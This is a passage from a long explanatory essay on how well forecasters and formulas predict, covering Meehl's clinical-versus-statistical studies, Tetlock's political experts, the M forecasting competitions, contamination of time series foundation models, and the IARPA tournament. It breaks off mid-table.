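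The most successful forecaster did impress Cowles. He traced its record back to 1903 and found that an investor who followed its advice for 40 years would have earned 3.3 percentage points a year more than one who held the shares in the Dow Jones industrial average. The forecaster tried to recognise when the market had turned and then followed the trend. Cowles thought this success was probably not all luck, because in his data prices that rose one month tended to rise the next. *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (Dimand and Veloce, 2010) reports that Cowles and another researcher showed in 1960 that this pattern came partly from the way he had averaged the prices.

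Cowles's verdict on William Peter Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, has not held up well either. Over 26 years, Hamilton made 90 forecasts of a change in the market, and Cowles judged 45 right and 45 wrong. Someone who followed them would have earned 12% a year, against 15.5% from holding the Dow Jones shares throughout. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar reviewed the same evidence in *The Dow Theory* (1998) and came to the opposite conclusion, because the verdict depended on the baseline, as it did with Siegert's summer temperatures. Hamilton's followers would have spent long periods out of the market, which exposed them to much less risk, and their return was high for the risk they took.

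It is also unusually hard to show skill at forecasting share prices. The economist John Cochrane made this point in reply to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011). If anyone could tell that the market would rise tomorrow, people would buy today until the price had already risen. An analyst may know a great deal about a company and still not beat a price that other analysts have set with the same knowledge.

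### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychiatrists who predict which prisoners will break parole don't have to beat a market price. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his crime and his previous offences, and scored him by the number that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than this score at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

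The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked how an expert should combine the facts she already has about a person. In clinical prediction, she weighs them in her head. In statistical or mechanical prediction, she enters them into a formula or table that always gives the same answer for the same facts. The facts may be subjective, such as an interviewer's rating, as long as a fixed rule combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula was at least as accurate as the experts in all 20. Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics were wrong and it should have counted as a tie.

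The experts often had more information than the rules used. In one of the studies, from 1943, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and reading their test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page form about their lives. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's school grades. It predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

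By the 1990s, Grove had found 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's. They covered medical diagnoses, success in jobs and training, violence, bankruptcies and much else. He left out studies in which the experts and the formula had judged different people, since one group might have been easier to judge, and studies in which the formula used information that the experts lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more. He counted a study as a win only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%.

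In the full analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, mechanical prediction beat the experts in 63 studies, tied in 65 and lost in eight. The early count in the 1996 paper was 64, 64 and eight. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and more training or experience did not help the experts catch up. The eight studies the experts won had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed these to chance and to the experts' extra information.

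In nearly half of the studies, the experts were about as good as the formula. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper. That makes sense for a clinic that already has a formula, but a tie does not show that experts predict badly. Many of the studies also concerned diagnosis, where the answer already existed. The studies are therefore good evidence about how people combine information, but weaker evidence about forecasts of wars or recessions.

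### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the weights in a formula hardly affect its accuracy, though statisticians choose them to fit past cases as closely as possible. He rescaled the facts so that a test score out of 800 and a grade out of 4 had the same spread, then added them up with equal weights.

His table of earlier results compares this with four other ways of predicting. The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

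| What people predicted | Judges | Formula copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

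The strangest result is in the second column of figures, where formulas copied from the judges predicted better than the judges did in every row. To copy a judge, a researcher records the judge's predictions for many cases and finds the weights that best reproduce them, without using the actual outcomes.

One reason is that the formula is consistent. A judge may give a file a high mark in the morning and a lower one after lunch, or after reading an outstanding application. Suppose that predictions made purely from her usual weights would have a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, but that half of the variance in her actual predictions comes from mood, order and distraction. If this half has nothing to do with the outcome, her own correlation is

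0.50 × √0.5 = 0.35

The Illinois judges and their copies are close to this pattern, with 0.33 and 0.50.

Consistency cannot be the whole explanation, though, because formulas with random weights are just as consistent. Dawes and a colleague chose the weights at random, 10,000 times for each example, fixing only the direction in which each fact counted, so that better test scores always helped a student. On average these formulas did about as well as the ones copied from the judges, and much better for the Oregon students. The judges' ideas about which facts mattered most therefore added little or nothing to their knowledge of which facts to consider and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

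Different weights usually give similar answers. Suppose X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale, and one person counts Y double while another counts X double. Their totals, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, still have a correlation of 0.80. When the facts are positively related, as grades and test scores usually are, the totals agree even more closely.

Fitted weights still do better when there are enough data. Dawes put the threshold at 15 to 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. The first row has 861 patients with 11 test scores each, or 78 cases per score, and fitted weights did clearly best. With only 90 students and ten facts about each, or nine cases per fact, equal weights did better. This is Shmueli's trade-off again, since nobody has to estimate equal weights from a small sample. Grove and Meehl found that simple sums did worse than fitted formulas across their 136 studies, but they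 meant sums of raw scores, which Dawes had warned against.

The experts' contribution is easiest to see in a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded a number of features in each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that used the features they had coded did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed the right things but combined them poorly.

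### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. A broken leg is so rare that no statistician would have included it in the formula, but a person can see at once that he won't go.

Experts see broken-leg exceptions too often. Notes from a course at the University of Minnesota, where Meehl taught, report that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula do worse than the formula alone. Each exception looks convincing to the person making it, and the formula's mistakes can look foolish. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. A hospital could test whether its own staff's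 overrides improve on the formula by recording each one and later checking whether the clinician or the formula was right.

Skilled people with good information can also come close to the formulas or match them. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and predicted which would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than formulas built to imitate their judgements. When another researcher rescaled the ratios, the formulas did better than the officers. But the simplest rule, which used only the ratio of assets to liabilities, was correct for 80% of the firms, and only nine of the 43 officers beat it.

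Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, conclude from nearly 300 publications that neither people nor formulas always forecast better. Which does better depends largely on how much relevant data exists and in what form. Meehl's clinicians had standard facts about many similar cases, which suits a formula, but political experts have such data for few of the questions they answer.

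### Expert Political Judgment

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock began scoring political experts because respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about almost everything, including how it was going. He ran a series of small forecasting tournaments from the 1980s until 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They included political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. More than half had doctorates, and the average participant had about 12 years of experience. They took part on condition that Tetlock not name them.

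Most questions offered three possible futures, one in which things stayed the same and two in which they changed in opposite directions. For example, an expert might have to give the probabilities that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next two years. The book's total of 82,361 forecasts includes each probability separately, while Gardner and Tetlock's total of some 28,000 includes each answered question once. Dividing 82,361 by three gives about 27,450, which is close to the smaller total.

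Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The weakest gave every possible answer the same probability, such as one third for each of three answers. He called this the chimp, after a chimpanzee throwing darts. A stronger one predicted either the base rate or a continuation of whatever had been happening recently. He also used formal statistical models, Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings, and the same experts answering questions outside their fields.

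The average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the extrapolation rules. The statistical models did best, and Tetlock found no subject on which people clearly beat even the crude rules. The undergraduates did worse than the chimp, so knowing something about the subject did help. But experts were hardly more accurate in their own fields than in others. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that the benefit of knowledge levels off at about what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had guessed this over lunch in the late 1980s. Tetlock and colleagues later found an exception in nuclear proliferation, where specialists beat generalists.

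People with doctorates barely outdid a "chimpanzee", but the comparison was harder than it sounds because the chimpanzee stood for giving all three answers equal probability. The score is half the sum of the squared errors on the three answers, so it runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Giving each answer one third scores 0.33 every time, whereas picking one at random and calling it certain would average 0.67.

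Now suppose an expert picks the right answer half the time, well above the one third expected from guessing, but always gives her choice 80% and the others 10% each. She scores 0.03 when she is right and 0.73 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.38, which is worse than the chimp's. With the same knowledge, she would have averaged 0.31 and beaten the chimp if she had said 50%, 25% and 25%, so she lost only because she was overconfident.

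### Foxes and hedgehogs

Overconfidence also explains much of the difference between the better and worse experts. Tetlock gave them a questionnaire about how they thought, and used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" and "foxes" to describe the results. Hedgehogs applied a single theory to many subjects, left out what did not fit, and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on several theories and sources, changed direction in the middle of an argument, and were more willing to say "maybe".

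The foxes narrowly beat the chimp and sometimes the extrapolation rules. The hedgehogs lost to both, and did worst on long-range questions in their own fields, where they knew enough to build an elaborate case for whatever their theory implied. Political views, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference to accuracy.

The two groups overlap. Experts who thought like foxes tended to forecast better, but because they weren't randomly assigned to think that way, the result doesn't show that a hedgehog would improve by copying them.

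### What happened to the chimp

The chimp comparison became much better known than the rest of the book. Harford still used it in October 2026, when he wrote that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". This is a fair description of the experts' average performance. Many people have taken it to mean that experts know nothing or that nobody can forecast politics, and Tetlock has objected to both readings. He and Gardner wrote in 2011 that it would be wrong to look only at the average, because one group of experts had shown real, if modest, foresight.

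According to *Superforecasting*, the average also hid a difference between short and long horizons. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year, but their accuracy fell close to chance on questions three to five years ahead. They were also usually too sure of themselves.

### Social scientists and societal change

One could still object that Tetlock's experts were giving opinions, and that social scientists might do better with data, time and a free choice of methods. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, gave them all three. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports the group's two tournaments, which began in 2020. Teams forecast monthly figures for the next year on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the main American parties, and prejudice against Black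 and Asian Americans. The organisers supplied past data for each subject. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts with newer data.

The baselines were very simple. One predicted the average of past values, another added random steps to the latest value (a random walk), and a third extended a straight line through the data. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these baselines or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

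Teams tended to have smaller errors if they had published expertise on the subject, included members from several disciplines, used simpler models or relied on past data. Subject experts did better than other social scientists, which is some comfort to the profession and differs from what Tetlock found. But the organisers did not assign these qualities at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Theories of ordinary social change were also hard to test fairly in 2020, the first year of a pandemic. However, the straight lines and averages were tested under the same conditions, and they used no theory at all.

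### Were the questions fair?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had asked mostly hard questions, on which informed people disagree. If Tetlock had included a few hundred easy ones, such as whether France would still exist the next year, the experts would have done far better than random guessing. Caplan is right, so "barely better than chance" describes how experts did on these questions, not how much they know about the world. His objection does less to weaken the comparisons of experts with extrapolation rules and of foxes with hedgehogs, because all of them faced the same questions. Easy questions about whether things will stay as they are would have helped a "no change" rule at least as much as the experts.

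Cochrane objected that economists mostly have a different aim, which is to work out what would happen if a government raised the minimum wage or cut taxes, and he thinks hedgehogs are better at this. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued from one simple theory in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down, when many economists with large computer models believed otherwise. Friedman was right, but Cochrane chose the example knowing how it had turned out. Another economist's simple theory may have failed as badly as those models did, and it would not appear in his essay. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who took part in the same exchange, pointed out that one cannot judge a method by collecting only its failures or only its successes.

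Gardner and Tetlock proposed testing such claims by having people on each side of a policy debate write down beforehand what they expected the policy to do and what evidence would make them admit they were wrong. This would expose some bad predictions, but it could not fully settle who was right about cause and effect, since nobody sees what would have happened without the policy.

### Did the experts have a reason to try?

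Tetlock's participants were anonymous volunteers, so they faced no consequences for a bad forecast. Perhaps they would have thought harder with money or a reputation at stake. The review by Zellner and colleagues offers only limited support for this. It cites a large analysis which found that paying people for accuracy sometimes improves their judgements but often does not. Payment helps when more effort would produce a better answer, but it can do harm on complicated problems, perhaps because people abandon simple rules that worked. Holding people accountable for their forecasts can also strengthen some biases. Several of the experts in the earlier studies also had strong incentives to be accurate. The fire insurers in Cowles's study were investing their own companies' money and still did worse than the average share.

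The economist Robin Hanson argued that careers depend on things other than accurate forecasts. Readers want pundits who are entertaining and easy to place, universities reward the mastery of difficult methods, and managers need support for their projects, which an honest forecast may threaten. When Hanson tried to sell companies a cheap way to forecast their own sales and deadlines, they usually accepted that it would be more accurate but did not buy it. The optimistic publications in Cowles's second study fit this account, and so do the pundits whom Gardner invited to join a later tournament. According to Tetlock, more than 90% declined, and some said that they did not make predictions.

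If Hanson is right, many experts have never had to learn to forecast. Weather forecasters state a probability, find out the next day whether it rained, and are among the best calibrated professional groups studied. Political experts rarely get such practice or feedback, and *Expert Political Judgment* measured how well they forecast without it. The book left open how much training, teamwork and regular scoring could improve people's forecasts, which Tetlock later tested in the Good Judgment Project.

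## Which statistical methods forecast best?

Formal statistical models forecast more accurately than any of the people in Tetlock's tournaments, experts included. Such models range from some simple enough to work out by hand to others that take days of computing. Researchers have compared them on thousands of real data series since the 1970s. For nearly 40 years the simple methods were about as accurate as the complex ones, but then complex methods began to do better.

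### How a forecasting competition works

A time series is a list of values recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. The organisers of a forecasting competition collect many series and hold back the last few values of each. Entrants see the rest and forecast the missing values. The organisers score every entry with the same error measure and also publish the scores of some baseline methods. Holding data back matters because a flexible method can fit the past almost perfectly by reproducing random variation that will not recur.

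Suppose a shop sold 100, 120, 90 and 110 lamps in four months, and the organisers hold back the next two months, when it sold 100 and 125. The simplest baseline repeats the last known value and forecasts 110 for both months. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate, called the level, and updates it after each month:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

The forecaster chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the errors on the known data. With α at 0.5, the level starts at 100, rises to 110 after the second month, falls back to 100 and ends at 105. That final level is the forecast for both missing months. With this α, the latest month counts for half of the final level, the month before for a quarter, and so on. Other versions also track a trend and a seasonal pattern.

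One common error measure is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = average of |actual value − forecast| / actual value × 100

Exponential smoothing misses by 5% in the first month and 16% in the second, so its MAPE is 10.5%. The baseline misses by 10% and 12%, for a MAPE of 11%. The gap is half a percentage point, or 4.5% of the baseline's error, and it is easy to confuse the two kinds of figure.

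The MAPE also treats high and low forecasts differently. Forecasting 150 when the shop sells 100 is an error of 50%, but forecasting 100 when it sells 150 is an error of 33%. If sales are close to zero, one small miss can dominate the average. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* lists the MAPE as the main measure in the first of the large competitions, while a later one used a symmetric version, the sMAPE, among other measures. The sMAPE divides by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so both misses count as 40%.

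### The 1979 study and its critics

In the 1970s the most admired forecasting method was the Box-Jenkins approach. An analyst using it studies graphs of a time series and picks a model from the ARIMA family, whose models predict each value from previous values and forecast errors. Many statisticians thought that each series followed some true model and that whoever identified it would forecast best.

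Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested a range of methods on 111 time series and presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society in 1979. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) recall in *The M4 competition* that single exponential smoothing beat Box-Jenkins by 2.61%, and that even a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change beat it by 1.4%.

The statistician Rob Hyndman quotes from the discussion that followed in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley insisted that a method's performance depended on the model the series followed and on the analyst's ability to identify it. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that Box-Jenkins could do so badly "if properly applied", and suggested that Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures.

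Chatfield's objection was personal, but it pointed to a real weakness in the design. Makridakis and Hibon had run every method themselves, so a method could have done poorly because they used it badly. For this reason, Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) do not count the 1979 study as a competition.

### M1 to M3

For the first proper competition, later called M1, Makridakis had experts run their own methods. In *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from companies, industries, national economies and population records. They held back the last six values of each yearly series, eight of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. The Box-Jenkins method took its expert more than an hour per series, so he ran it on a sample of 111.

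On that sample, Box-Jenkins ranked an average of 0.09 places below seasonally adjusted exponential smoothing, less than the 0.36 places needed for statistical significance. Methods that also tracked a trend did better than plain smoothing on yearly and quarterly data, but mostly worse on monthly data. The 1982 paper suggests that sophisticated methods lose their advantage when a series contains a lot of randomness, which fits Shmueli's account of how a cruder model can predict better than a correct one. Averaging the forecasts of several methods also worked well, which the theory of aggregation explains.

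According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition*, the economist Paul Newbold still objected that one competition could not decide such a complicated matter. Makridakis ran more competitions. In M2, published in 1993, entrants received new data and feedback between rounds, and the findings were similar.

M3, published in 2000, had 3,003 series. A method called Theta won with an average sMAPE of 13.01%, against 14.01% for an automatic version of Box-Jenkins. Makridakis and Hibon again concluded that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate. Hyndman points out that this was a strange reading at the time, because the published description of Theta was highly complicated. He and a colleague did not show until 2003 that it amounts to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing. The commercial program ForecastPro, also among the best performers,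 was not simple and chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series.

Neural networks, which learn patterns by adjusting thousands or millions of internal weights, did poorly. M3 had one such entry. A competition organised in 2006 to attract more used 111 of the monthly M3 series and received over 60 algorithms, none of which beat the original M3 entrants. As late as 2018, *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, found that eight traditional methods beat popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 M3 series at every horizon. Hyndman's explanation is that the longest M3 series had only 126 values, far too few to train a network.

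### How complex methods began to win

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, including weekly, daily and hourly ones. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 50 of the 248 participants forecast them all. The main baseline, Comb, was the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with an sMAPE 9.4% lower than Comb's. Sixteen methods beat Comb, by 4.49% on average.

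*A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winning entry. It uses exponential smoothing to track the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a neural network to forecast the values after adjusting for both. The network learns from many series at once, a technique called cross-learning. A single series of 120 monthly values is too little data to train a network, but thousands of series can be enough if they share patterns. The runner-up also learned across series, to decide how much weight to give each of eight forecasting methods.

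Machine learning on its own still did badly. According to the organisers' first report, *The M4 Competition*, none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted "no change" forecast. This may be due as much to those six entries as to machine learning in general. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) describes a later test on the M4 data in which simple off-the-shelf machine learning beat the statistical methods on hourly series and came close to Smyl's accuracy.

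Makridakis and Petropoulos call the years before M4 a long "forecasting winter". They contrast Smyl's 19.3% improvement over seasonally adjusted "no change" with the 1979 study, in which Box-Jenkins did 1.4% worse than the same baseline. But this compares the best method of 2018 with a losing method of 1979. They also report that Theta beat the same baseline by 2.46% in M3. If this figure is in percentage points, as their other M3 figures suggest, Theta removed about 16% of the baseline's error. The winner's advantage over "no change" may therefore have grown only a little between 2000 and 2018, and the larger change was that the best method was now complex.

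They credit the change mainly to a new generation of full-time forecasters with strong programming skills, and also to better machine learning and faster computers. One participant told them he had kept five home computers running almost constantly for four and a half months to choose his methods. *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* (2020) puts more weight on cross-learning, and warns that the extra accuracy requires a huge amount of development and computing time. The advice from M1 may still be right for a company that forecasts a few short, noisy series, because it gains little from cross-learning.

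M5 suited machine-learning methods much better, and they took the top places. Entrants forecast sales at the American retailer Walmart, using series arranged in a hierarchy, and unlike M4 entrants they also had information about outside influences on those sales. A product's sales in one shop can help to predict its sales in another, whereas an M4 entrant might have had a hospital's admissions alongside a factory's output.

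M5 resembled the contests on Kaggle, an online platform for data scientists. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of these contests and complained that forecasting researchers had largely overlooked them. The six contests used daily and weekly data, with outside variables, business hierarchies or both, and many of the best entrants relied on cross-learning. So the M competitions before M5 had fairly tested methods for short, separate series, but businesses also need to forecast other kinds.

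### M6 and the market

Complexity helped much less in M6, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023. Teams forecast the returns of 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that people can buy like shares (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Every four weeks for 12 rounds, each team gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. The score adds up squared errors over the boundaries between the fifths, much as the continuous ranked probability score does for temperatures. The baseline gave every asset a 20% chance of each fifth, so its average score across the 100 assets was always 0.16.

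Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat this baseline over the year, and three beat it in all 12 rounds. The median team scored 0.162, slightly worse than the baseline, which assumes no knowledge. Even the 38 successful teams were overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Teams also chose investments, and 47 did better than a portfolio that held equal amounts of every asset. Only 11 teams beat both baselines, and none of them beat the forecasting baseline by more than 2.2%.

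Part of the poor showing comes from teams that lost interest, since 39 submitted once and never updated their forecasts. But the result agrees with what Cowles found in the 1930s, and with Cochrane's point that prices already reflect what other analysts know. M6 also had a design advantage over M1, M3, M4 and M5, because nobody could have known the answers in advance, whereas entrants in the earlier competitions forecast values that had already been recorded.

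### Armstrong's principles

Armstrong saw the M competitions as a model for research. He thought scholars usually develop a favourite method and then look for evidence to support it, while the competitions tested rival methods on the same data. By his count in 1989, nearly 60% of empirical papers in the two main forecasting journals tested competing hypotheses, which he considered uncommon in management science. He meant his 139 principles to turn such comparisons into advice practitioners could follow.

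The evidence behind the principles is uneven. The advice to combine forecasts has some of the strongest support, because averages did well in M1 and 12 of the 17 most accurate M4 methods were combinations. Splitting a problem into parts has much less support, since the 42% reduction in error came from only three studies. Armstrong and Green also selected the papers themselves, so readers cannot tell how many unfavourable comparisons they left out.

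Other principles hold only under certain conditions. In 1978 Armstrong concluded that methods using only a series' past values often beat models with explanatory variables such as income or prices. In a 2011 tourism forecasting competition, researchers argued that such variables help if their effect stays the same and the forecaster knows their future values or can forecast them well. A power company can use temperature to forecast electricity demand because it has good temperature forecasts for the next few days. A tourist board that wants to use next year's exchange rate must forecast that rate first.

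Armstrong's preference for simple methods also holds only for some kinds of data. Simple methods did well on short, separate series in the competitions up to M3, but badly on large collections of related series. Knowing this limit makes the principles more useful, provided they are revised when new competitions contradict them.

### Pretrained models

Time series foundation models extend cross-learning. Developers train such a model once, on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users can then apply it to new series without fitting anything. Chronos, for example, converts the values of a series into a fixed vocabulary of symbols and learns to predict the next symbol, as a language model learns to predict the next word.

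Researchers test whether these models beat well-tuned exponential smoothing or ARIMA on benchmarks, which are standard collections of time series. But the people who build benchmarks draw on the same public archives as those who train the models. *TSFMAudit* (2026) describes how this overlap can make the models look better than they are, and why it is hard to find when the same data circulate under different names and versions. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that progress on the popular benchmarks has slowed, making it harder to tell real improvements from noise and the effects of leaked test data.

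A leak is direct if the model was trained on the same values it later "forecasts", and indirect if it was trained on related series from the same period. For instance, training on airline bookings from the spring of 2020 gives a model some information about the pandemic before it forecasts hotel bookings for those months.

Estimates of how much this contamination matters vary widely. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, describe two earlier experiments. In one, researchers retrained the Moirai model without the series related to their benchmark, and it did worse than the original on most of the affected data. In the other, adding related series from the same period to a small model's training data changed its error by about 12% on average.

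Yang and colleagues ran a more careful test with American rain gauges. They took 299 stretches of daily records they had found in Chronos's training files, and 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network and years. They gave Chronos 512 days of each stretch, had it forecast the next 64, and used a logarithmic score to grade the probabilities it gave to the actual rainfall. If training on a gauge's records had helped, Chronos should have done better on the first group. It did slightly worse, and so did five models that had apparently not been trained on either group, which suggests that the first group's gauges were harder to forecast. After an adjustment for difficulty, the results were consistent with an advantage of at most 5.2%, or 5.7% if nearby gauges are treated as dependent on each other.

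They then copied rainfall series into the training data of several models and counted how many times a model had to be trained on a series before it forecast that series noticeably better. One version of Chronos needed about 20 exposures, but its original training had covered each day of the gauge records only about once. TimesFM, from another model family, needed about ten and also benefited from near-copies. A small effect for Chronos on rainfall is therefore weak evidence about other models and other data.

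Even a 5% advantage could matter in a close contest. The 16 methods that beat Comb in M4 did so by less than 5% on average, although on a different measure. The choice of measure also caused a problem similar to the one Finley's critics had raised. About 73% of days were dry, and on one popular measure Chronos scored 0.6398, exactly the same as a forecast of no rain on any day.

The best current answer is that pretrained models are convenient and may well be more accurate than tuned statistical methods, but public benchmark scores can't show this. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls for tests on data from after a model's training, including fast-paced competitions on unreleased data. Yang and colleagues warn that new data may be easier or harder to forecast than old data. In their study, rainfall from 2024 onwards was easier to forecast, by about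 twice the difference they were trying to measure. Comparing a model's scores on old and new series therefore can't show how much it had memorised. Chronos and exponential smoothing can still be compared on the same new series, since both would face the same weather.

### Can others get the same results?

Makridakis and colleagues made replication a ground rule of M1. In 1982, anyone who wanted to check the results could write to the nearest of three authors and ask for a computer tape with the data, forecasts and scoring programs. Most of the methods ran automatically, so running the same program again would give the same forecasts. Box-Jenkins was an exception, because it depended on an analyst's choices.

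By the M3 competition, reproducing forecasts had become harder. ForecastPro's owners kept its algorithm secret, so outsiders could check its forecasts but not reproduce them. Even the scores are slightly uncertain. Recalculating Theta's sMAPE from the stored forecasts gives 12.76% instead of the published 13.01%, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

The organisers of M4 asked entrants to publish their code, and then ran it themselves. They fully reproduced almost half of the submitted methods, including the top nine. There seems to be no comparable figure for forecasting research as a whole, but the rate for ordinary papers may well be lower, since their authors are often not required to share code. In the 2018 comparison on M3 data, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos could not reproduce an earlier published result.

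Rerunning the same code only confirms that someone reported a result correctly. Researchers need new series to test whether a method works, and the field has a better record on such tests. Combining forecasts has helped in every M competition and in other researchers' studies going back to 1974. The finding that simple methods match complex ones also held up in several repetitions, until entrants in M4 had enough data to overturn it.

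## Can people be selected and trained to forecast better?

Tetlock's study of political experts left open how much people could improve. In 2011 an American intelligence agency began paying researchers to find out, in a four-year tournament. The winning researchers improved their forecasts by training people for an hour, having them work in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together, though they tested the last method much less rigorously than the other two.

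### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research that may help US intelligence agencies. It ran a forecasting contest between five university-based teams, each with its own volunteers and methods. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The teams submitted probabilities every day and competed for the best Brier score.

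Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) reports that IARPA hoped teams would beat the simple average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. Tetlock's team passed the 50% target in the first year. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report that the tournament had recruited more than 25,000 forecasters by 2015, but the experiments described here involved far fewer people.

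The official entries combined many people's forecasts by formula, so the victory is weak evidence about individuals. Tetlock credits the formulas with an improvement of about 35%, and recruitment, training and teamwork with roughly 10% each. The experiments that the project ran among its own forecasters provide better evidence about individuals.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. The project paid those who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second. These payments didn't depend on accuracy, which the project rewarded only with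 a public ranking.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of training (none, probability training, or training in imagining scenarios) and three ways of working (alone, alone but seeing how others' forecasts were distributed, or in online teams of up to 25). Another 653 people traded in prediction markets. In the second year, the researchers kept only probability training, teams, solo work and markets, and added a group for the best performers.

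Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked. Each forecast stood until its author changed it, and the project averaged the daily scores. Because people chose which questions to answer, someone could have earned a good average by picking easy ones. To prevent this, the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question and measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit that depends on how widely the scores on that question varied.

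### An hour of training

The probability training took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. It taught people to start from a comparison class, a group of similar cases that supplies a base rate (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). It also taught them to consider historical trends, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they exist, and avoid common biases such as overconfidence. Later versions added advice on politics, such as how to find out who holds power and what rules an institution follows.

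Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries and about 17% of those in the Middle East had such weapons. Analysts had good reasons to estimate a higher probability for Iraq, since it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered any base rate before expressing high confidence.

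The table compares individuals who received the probability training with those who received none. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes that Chang and colleagues published.

| Year | Trained | Untrained | Reduction in Brier score | Gap in standard deviations (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
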